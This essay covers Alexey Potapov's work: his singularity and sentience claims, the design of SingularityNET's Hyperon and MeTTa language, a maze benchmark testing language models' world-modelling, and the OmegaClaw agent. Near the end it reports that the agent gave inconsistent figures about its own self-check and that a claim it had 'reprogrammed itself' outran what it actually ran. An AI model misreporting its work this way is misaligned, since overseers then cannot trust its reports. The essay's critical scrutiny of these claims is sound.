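Potapov's later public statements are more about whether AGI will come than about what it should value. His article *Technological Singularity: What Do We Really Know?* appeared in the journal *Information* in April 2018, and Logan and Braga (2020) reprinted it in *AI and the Singularity* alongside essays by sceptics. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes unbounded. Many people equate it with the creation of superhuman AI, but Potapov wanted a definition that would hold even if AGI on digital computers proved impossible.

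He based it on Valentin Turchin's theory of metasystem transitions, in which a new system emerges that controls existing ones. Turchin's sequence is movement, irritability (a response to stimuli), simple reflexes, associations, thought and culture, with each stage controlling the one before it. Potapov argued that complexity grows exponentially after each transition, and that each time the growth is faster and the next transition comes sooner. Extended without limit, the curve reaches infinity within a few decades, but he did not expect this literally and thought growth would eventually slow. He predicted another transition, probably based on human culture, to a system whose complexity doubles in less than half a year.

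The dates behind the curve come largely from lists of key events collected by Ray Kurzweil. People remember recent events better than distant ones, which could make history seem to accelerate even if it did not. Potapov also gave no common measure of complexity for cells, brains and cultures, so it would be hard to check whether complexity had doubled.

He doubted that people could stop the process, because every country and company would have to give up the relevant technologies. Governments could only speed up or slow down their development. He expected AGI to arrive before brain uploading and to develop faster, since a system that knows its own design can improve it more easily. This complicates the 2013 plan, because a system that improves itself quickly may have a very short infancy.

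Potapov thought it useless to argue about whether the singularity will happen as a specific event, because the answer depends on the definition. People were still arguing about it in August 2026, when van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had declared the singularity here. Two South African experts agreed on the test for it but disagreed about whether it had been met, according to the same report.

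Potapov has become bolder about sentience. In 2018 he wrote that a superintelligence might need only general intelligence, in which case objections based on consciousness would not apply. At Web Summit Rio in April 2024, he said AGI will inevitably be sentient. According to Web Summit, his reasons were that future agents will have long-term memory of events, skills and facts, connected to their reasoning and decisions, and that people will accept a system as conscious if it is completely indistinguishable from one that is.

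Neither reason justifies the word "inevitable". Memory may be necessary for a humanlike mind, but a computer can store and use records without feeling anything. The second reason is a prediction about what people will believe, and people can be wrong.

The philosopher John Searle's best-known argument is against this kind of inference. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers could be perfect, yet the person would understand none of them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for a mind. Potapov had pointed out in 2018 that Searle's criticism applies only to digital computers, not to every possible machine. But SingularityNET's systems run on digital computers, so this does not help the 2024 claim. Many philosophers give a better reply, that the understanding belongs to the person and the rule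 book as a whole. The dispute is still open. Logan and Braga reject machine minds on broader grounds, listing many traits they consider unique to humans, including emotion, intuition and humour. They mostly assume that machines cannot have these traits, so their case is weaker than Searle's.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman largely agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither defined the term. If Huang and Brockman are right, Potapov's prediction should already apply to Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when the setup preserved its reasoning between requests. This kind of memory clearly helped it solve problems, but the scores are not evidence that it feels anything.

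Someone in the Rio audience also asked whether AGI could "kill us all". Vita Potapova, who managed the Hyperon project, said it was possible. According to Web Summit, Potapov said nobody should use AGI as a weapon, and that people should reduce the risks by building it together, because a worldwide ban would be very difficult. Collaboration has a similar weakness, since it does not bind developers who refuse to take part.

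Potapov and Goertzel also share an author page at The Next Web, a technology news site. The site's article *What are neural-symbolic AI methods and why will they dominate 2020?* (2020) is probably theirs, as it refers to "our AI team" at SingularityNET. It argues for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning and warns that people cannot fully interpret or rely on the results of neural networks, especially in new situations, but it does not discuss what an AGI should value.

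Potapov does not seem to have published on empathy since 2013. The closest idea at SingularityNET comes from Goertzel, who told TechRadar, in *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, that the best people can do is direct AGIs towards being compassionate and helpful.

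## Building Hyperon and the MeTTa language

Potapov and his colleagues at SingularityNET redesigned OpenCog as Hyperon. OpenCog grew out of Goertzel's Novamente Cognition Engine, large parts of which became open source in 2008. OpenCog lets logical reasoning, evolutionary search and other methods share one store of knowledge.

### Joining neural networks to symbols

A neural network can recognise a frog in a photograph, but the information it has learned is spread over millions of numbers that nobody can read as statements. A symbolic program works with readable statements such as "Sam is a frog" and derives new ones by rules, but something has to supply the initial statements. Neural-symbolic integration combines the two approaches. If someone asks whether the animal to the left of the cat can swim, a network could find the animals in the picture, and rules could work out which one is to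 the left of the cat and whether that kind of animal can swim.

Before Hyperon, Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, another OpenCog developer, tried this by connecting OpenCog to Torch, a library for building neural networks. The connection worked, but Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe it in *OpenCog Hyperon* as somewhat inefficient, because OpenCog was considerably slower than neural-network software, especially when that software ran on graphics processors. Training a network means repeating a calculation a huge number of times, so a slow symbolic step can delay the whole process.

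Speed was only one reason for starting again, and their account gives no timings. OpenCog was also hard to use and scale up, and its developers wanted to build newer mathematical ideas into its foundations. Around 2020, several of them began to consider rewriting it almost from scratch, and the result was Hyperon.

### A store of nested expressions

Hyperon keeps its knowledge in Atomspace, a redesigned version of the store that Novamente and OpenCog had used. In an ordinary graph database, a link joins two things, as in "Sam – is a – frog". In Atomspace, a link can also join other links. For example, the expression `(Tom believes (Sam is a frog))` contains a whole statement and can itself be part of another expression. Potapov calls this structure a metagraph and considers it crucial for complex statements. It also suits program code, which consists of nested expressions.

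The team considered using an existing database. Potapov's main objection was that no query engine allowed variables in both the query and the stored entries, a feature Hyperon needs for its most basic operation. The old OpenCog had a powerful pattern matcher by Linas Vepstas that could transform the stored entries while searching them. For Hyperon, the team simplified the matcher and moved the programming into a new language built around it, MeTTa.

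### How MeTTa runs a program

That language is MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. (Goertzel has pointed out that *metta* is also the Buddhist term for loving-kindness.) Potapov wrote the explanation of it in the 2023 paper. Everything in a MeTTa program is one of four kinds of atom:

- A symbol is a name, such as `Fritz`.
- A variable, such as `$x`, can stand for any atom.
- A grounded atom wraps something from outside the language, such as a number or a Python function.
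- An expression is a list of atoms in brackets, and can contain other expressions.

The basic operation is matching. If Atomspace contains `(Sophia is a robot)`, the query `($x is a robot)` finds it and sets `$x` to `Sophia`. Any database can do something similar, but MeTTa can also match expressions when both the query and the stored expression contain variables. If Atomspace contains the general rule `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))` and the query is `(Implies (Human Socrates) $y)`, MeTTa looks for values that make the two expressions identical. It sets `$x` to `Socrates` and `$y` to `(Mortal Socrates)`.

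This two-sided matching, called unification, fails if a variable would need two different values. For example, `($x ($x C D) A)` cannot match `(A (B C D) A)`, because `$x` would have to be both `A` and `B`.

MeTTa uses the same operation to calculate. An equation `(= a b)` means that `a` can be evaluated as `b`, but not the reverse. To evaluate an expression, the interpreter searches Atomspace for an equation whose left side matches it, then evaluates the right side. When no equation matches, the interpreter returns the expression it has reached.

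Potapov's example is the addition of whole numbers. `Z` stands for zero and `S` for "one more than", so `(S Z)` is 1 and `(S (S Z))` is 2. Two equations are enough:

```
(= (add (S $x) $y) (add $x (S $y)))
(= (add Z $x) $x)
```

The first moves one unit from the first number to the second, and the second equation states that adding something to zero leaves it unchanged. To work out one plus one, the program evaluates `(add (S Z) (S Z))`:

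1. MeTTa searches for `(= (add (S Z) (S Z)) $r)`. The first equation matches if `$x` is `Z` and `$y` is `(S Z)`, which makes `$r` equal to `(add Z (S (S Z)))`.
2. It searches for `(= (add Z (S (S Z))) $r)`. The second equation matches, and `$r` is now `(S (S Z))`.
3. It searches for `(= (S (S Z)) $r)` and finds nothing, so the answer is `(S (S Z))`, or 2.

The equations are still ordinary entries in the knowledge base, so a program can also query them. The query `(= (add $x $y) Z)` looks for an equation that gives zero directly. Only the second equation matches, with both variables equal to `Z`.

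Another of Potapov's examples shows why it is useful to write functions and knowledge in the same form. The program contains two facts, that Fritz croaks and that Fritz eats flies, and two rules. Under the first rule, anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog. Under the second, `(= (green $x) (frog $x))`, every frog is green. The facts are also equations, and the first is written `(= (croaks Fritz) True)`.

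To answer "is Fritz green?", MeTTa evaluates `(green Fritz)`. This becomes `(frog Fritz)`, then a check that Fritz croaks and eats flies, and finally `True`. To answer "who is green?", it evaluates `(if (green $x) $x (no-answer))`. The same rules turn `(green $x)` into a search for something that croaks and eats flies, so no separate search procedure is needed. The entry about croaking sets `$x` to `Fritz`, the entry about flies also matches, and the answer is `Fritz`.

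If a program contains no facts about Sam, MeTTa evaluates a query about Sam to `(and (croaks Sam) (eat_flies Sam))` rather than `False`. This expression shows which conditions still need to be checked.

This is close to what Potapov wanted in 2016, when he hoped that a system would find the missing number in a sum from its knowledge of arithmetic, without guessing. But a query can have many answers, and each answer can lead to further queries, so the possibilities multiply quickly in a large knowledge base. MeTTa finds the rules that apply but does not determine which are worth following, the question Potapov had left open.

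### Outside code and programs that change themselves

When an expression begins with an executable grounded atom, MeTTa runs the code inside it. This lets Hyperon connect neural networks to symbols more directly than the Torch experiment did. A rule can call an image-recognition network the same way it calls `frog`. Goertzel and colleagues also describe wrapping a whole network so that a program can query it as if it were an Atomspace. The drawback is that MeTTa can reason about rules written in MeTTa but not about the code inside a grounded atom.

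A MeTTa program can also add and remove atoms. Since its own equations are atoms, it can delete the rule that frogs are green and add another while it is running. Goertzel (2021), in *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"*, saw this as central to Hyperon because learning algorithms would have the same form as the knowledge they learn, so they could work on themselves. Recognising which changes are improvements is harder than making them, and nothing in the language helps the system do that.

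### Did AGI need another language?

Goertzel had tried to create languages for AGI in the mid-1990s and concluded that serious researchers should probably resist the temptation. He said they too often hoped a better language would make AGI easier, then found 30 years later that they had spent most of their careers on language design. He defended MeTTa by saying that the team had already built several prototype systems with other tools, and so had a good idea of what it needed.

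Potapov argued more specifically that Prolog, the classic logic language, and Agda, which helps people write proofs, are each built around one style of reasoning, whereas Hyperon was meant to combine many. Prolog has extensions for probability, but they are separate projects that do not work together. In probabilistic languages such as Church, a researcher who wants to analyse how a program ran has to hack into the interpreter. He also argued that none of these languages has a built-in knowledge base of the kind cognitive architectures use.

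He also considered making Hyperon a Python library, like the neural-network library PyTorch. But the inference rules would then tend to be written in Python, where Hyperon could run them but not reason about or rewrite them. Potapov noted that many symbolic systems are already built this way and are incompatible with each other for the same reason.

This is a good argument for giving Hyperon an internal language, as most cognitive architectures have, but a weaker one for a full programming language with its own syntax, which Potapov conceded was "the matter of convenience". It is also a weaker argument against using Lisp, because Lisp programs are already lists that other programs can read and change, although Lisp has no built-in unification. MeTTa looks a lot like Lisp. In 2021 Goertzel thought this was fairly likely to change, but it hadn't changed two years later.

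### The costs

In the same 2023 paper, Adam Vandervorst, one of MeTTa's developers, writes frankly about the language's problems. MeTTa has no special word for defining a function, and a program can rename almost anything, including the equals sign. Vandervorst took the definition `(= (succ $x) (S $x))` and changed only the names to get `(If (Has $money) (make $money))`. The computer treats the two the same, but a human reader would misunderstand the second.

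A misspelled name can also go unnoticed, because an expression with no matching equation evaluates to itself instead of producing an error message. The addition example printed in the 2023 paper contains such a mistake. One "Add" has a capital letter, and no equation matches it, so a computer running the example would stop at `(Add Z (S (S Z)))` and return that as the answer.

Unification also takes a lot of computation. Vandervorst called it "a heavy hammer" that many tasks do not need, and programmers always have to allow for it behaving unexpectedly. Unless a compiler prevents it, MeTTa reruns a nested query for every result of the outer query, so a thousand results lead to a thousand more searches.

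Grounded atoms also cause problems. One developer's program used a comma to mean a pair, and it broke when the team changed the code behind `match` so that a comma joined two queries. Vandervorst thought better editors, documentation and warnings could solve much of this, but most of them did not exist yet. Goertzel's earlier warning applies here, since building these tools takes time that the team could have spent on AGI.

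### Who did what

Potapov wrote the first MeTTa specification in 2021. That December, Goertzel described it as a semi-formal document that explained the language mainly through examples. A prototype interpreter was still in progress at the time. The 2023 paper names Potapov, Andre Senna and Matthew Iklé as major co-creators of Hyperon, and Potapov and Bogdanov as the core MeTTa developers.

Greg Meredith, who designs languages for running many processes at once, worked with Potapov, Bogdanov and Vandervorst on a mathematical definition of how MeTTa runs. Vandervorst also wrote a version of the language for testing ideas that closely follows this definition. Goertzel supplied much of the AGI theory behind Hyperon and argued that its main algorithms could all be written as similar operations on metagraphs. Senna led the work on distributing Atomspace across several computers. His prototype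 ran on five servers with 300 million atoms, and he called its response times "encouraging" but gave no figures.

### Language models as a part or as the whole

When the Hyperon paper appeared in October 2023, large language models dominated AI. Potapov recognised their strengths but wrote that connecting existing models to a knowledge graph and a reasoning system, especially through prompts, was "arguably not enough for achieving human-level AGI". He preferred to treat them as specialised modules, comparable to reflexes or skills, controlled by explicit knowledge and reasoning. He also saw problems for Hyperon, whose metagraphs would have to hold at least as much information as a language model takes in, and which would have to avoid the brittleness of older symbolic systems, which often failed in situations their designers had not foreseen.

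The paper also described language models as mostly recycling existing knowledge and struggling with the long chains of reasoning behind groundbreaking theorems. By late 2026 this description was out of date, because language models had proved several open conjectures in mathematics.

These proofs make Potapov's preferred arrangement look less necessary. If a language model can carry out a long and original argument by itself, it is doing much of the reasoning he wanted to give to a separate system. But the proofs do not refute his own claim, which was about the models of 2023 and about human-level AGI in general. His main reason was that an AGI must deal with real situations that are richer than any description in words. A mathematical conjecture can be written down completely, and a computer can check the answer, but neither is possible with a messy kitchen.

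Potapov returned to the subject in *The Role of LLMs in AGI*, a paper with Vita Potapova at the AGI conference in Reykjavik in August 2025 (listed in dblp's *18th AGI 2025*). He later summarised it as a detailed discussion of how the design and training of language models lead to their practical limitations.

### A test with hidden mazes

He then built a test of one such limitation. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, argued that training a model to predict the next word does not require it to keep a lasting picture of the world. In his mazes, the player starts out knowing only the size of the grid and the starting square, and gets a short text reply after each move, such as that a wall is in the way. The player has to find a key, open a treasure chest and leave by the only exit within a limited number of steps. In some mazes, rivers sweep the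 player along in an unknown direction, and pits teleport the player to other pits. A reply may then fit several squares, so the player has to keep track of several possible positions.

Potapov first tested small, cheap models, which received the rules and the full history of moves but could not make notes. Each model made 100 attempts at each set of mazes. The table shows the percentage that succeeded under the more generous step limit, for four of the seven sets:

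| Mazes | Random moves | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Light | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, no rivers or pits | 24.3 | 11 | 65 | 79 | 28 |
| 4×4, no rivers or pits | 9.2 | 4 | 8 | 39 | 17 |
| 4×3, rivers and pits | 20.6 | 10 | 25 | 27 | 9 |
| 5×4, rivers and pits | 3.2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-4o Mini did worse than random moves in all seven sets. On the 5×4 mazes, none of the four models beat random moves. In a few runs on those mazes, the stronger GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40%. Potapov then asked the models to write a note about their position and plans before each move. The two stronger models' success rates rose to 60% and 70%, while the small models scored zero.

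Potapov concluded that the models do not build this information internally, although it follows from the history they already have. He may be right, but writing a note also gives a model more computation before each move and helps it stick to a plan. He called the results without notes "incomparable to humans" but published no human scores, and he did not run a Hyperon agent through the mazes, which would have been the obvious comparison.

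He expected much better results from agents that write an explicit model of the maze, such as a map or a simulator. He cited a 2026 paper by S. Rodionov, presumably his old AIDEUS partner, on agents that write small programs to simulate the games in ARC-AGI-3. Potapov accepted that this approach largely solves the benchmark but thought it insufficient for AGI. This is a little surprising, because the two men had wanted universal induction to find a short program that reproduces everything an agent has observed. It is unclear why such a program should be less significant when the agent keeps it in a file.

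Potapov also gave the example of Minecraft, where he argued that agents built from vision and language models could remember places they had seen but had no map for finding their way back. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) appeared three months later. Beating the game normally involves long journeys to find materials and a hidden portal, so navigation is evidently no longer a barrier to finishing it. The win alone does not show whether the agents kept a map inside the model, in written notes or in some other tool.

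### Hyperon's first conversational agent

In 2026 the Hyperon project produced its own agent, OmegaClaw. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel called it the project's first result that an average person could chat with. Its main developer, SingularityNET researcher Patrick Hammer, started with a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa. An ordinary language model handles the dialogue, and Atomspace serves as the agent's memory. This design is close to the combination that Potapov had thought insufficient in 2023, and Goertzel agreed that OmegaClaw was not human-level AGI.

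Goertzel's main evidence for its promise is a conversation about honesty with the first OmegaClaw agent, which the team named Max Botnick. He gave it a mathematical paper he had produced with help from other language models. The agent objected that a system cannot correct dishonesty it cannot detect, and suggested regular checks for contradictions between different parts of its memory. Goertzel agreed with the objection and revised the paper. To support its point, the agent cited an earlier check of seven of its beliefs about itself, which had found some of them inflated.

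The objection is good, but the evidence behind it is weak. The agent first reported that a colleague's questions had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, and later that they had exposed two. Goertzel treated the second figure as a measurement and did not mention the difference. He also wrote in his subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself". When he asked it a few days later, however, the agent replied that it had built the new checks but was not running them in its continuous loop.

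Goertzel listed several things OmegaClaw still lacked, including sophisticated inference control, the ability to choose which lines of reasoning to follow.
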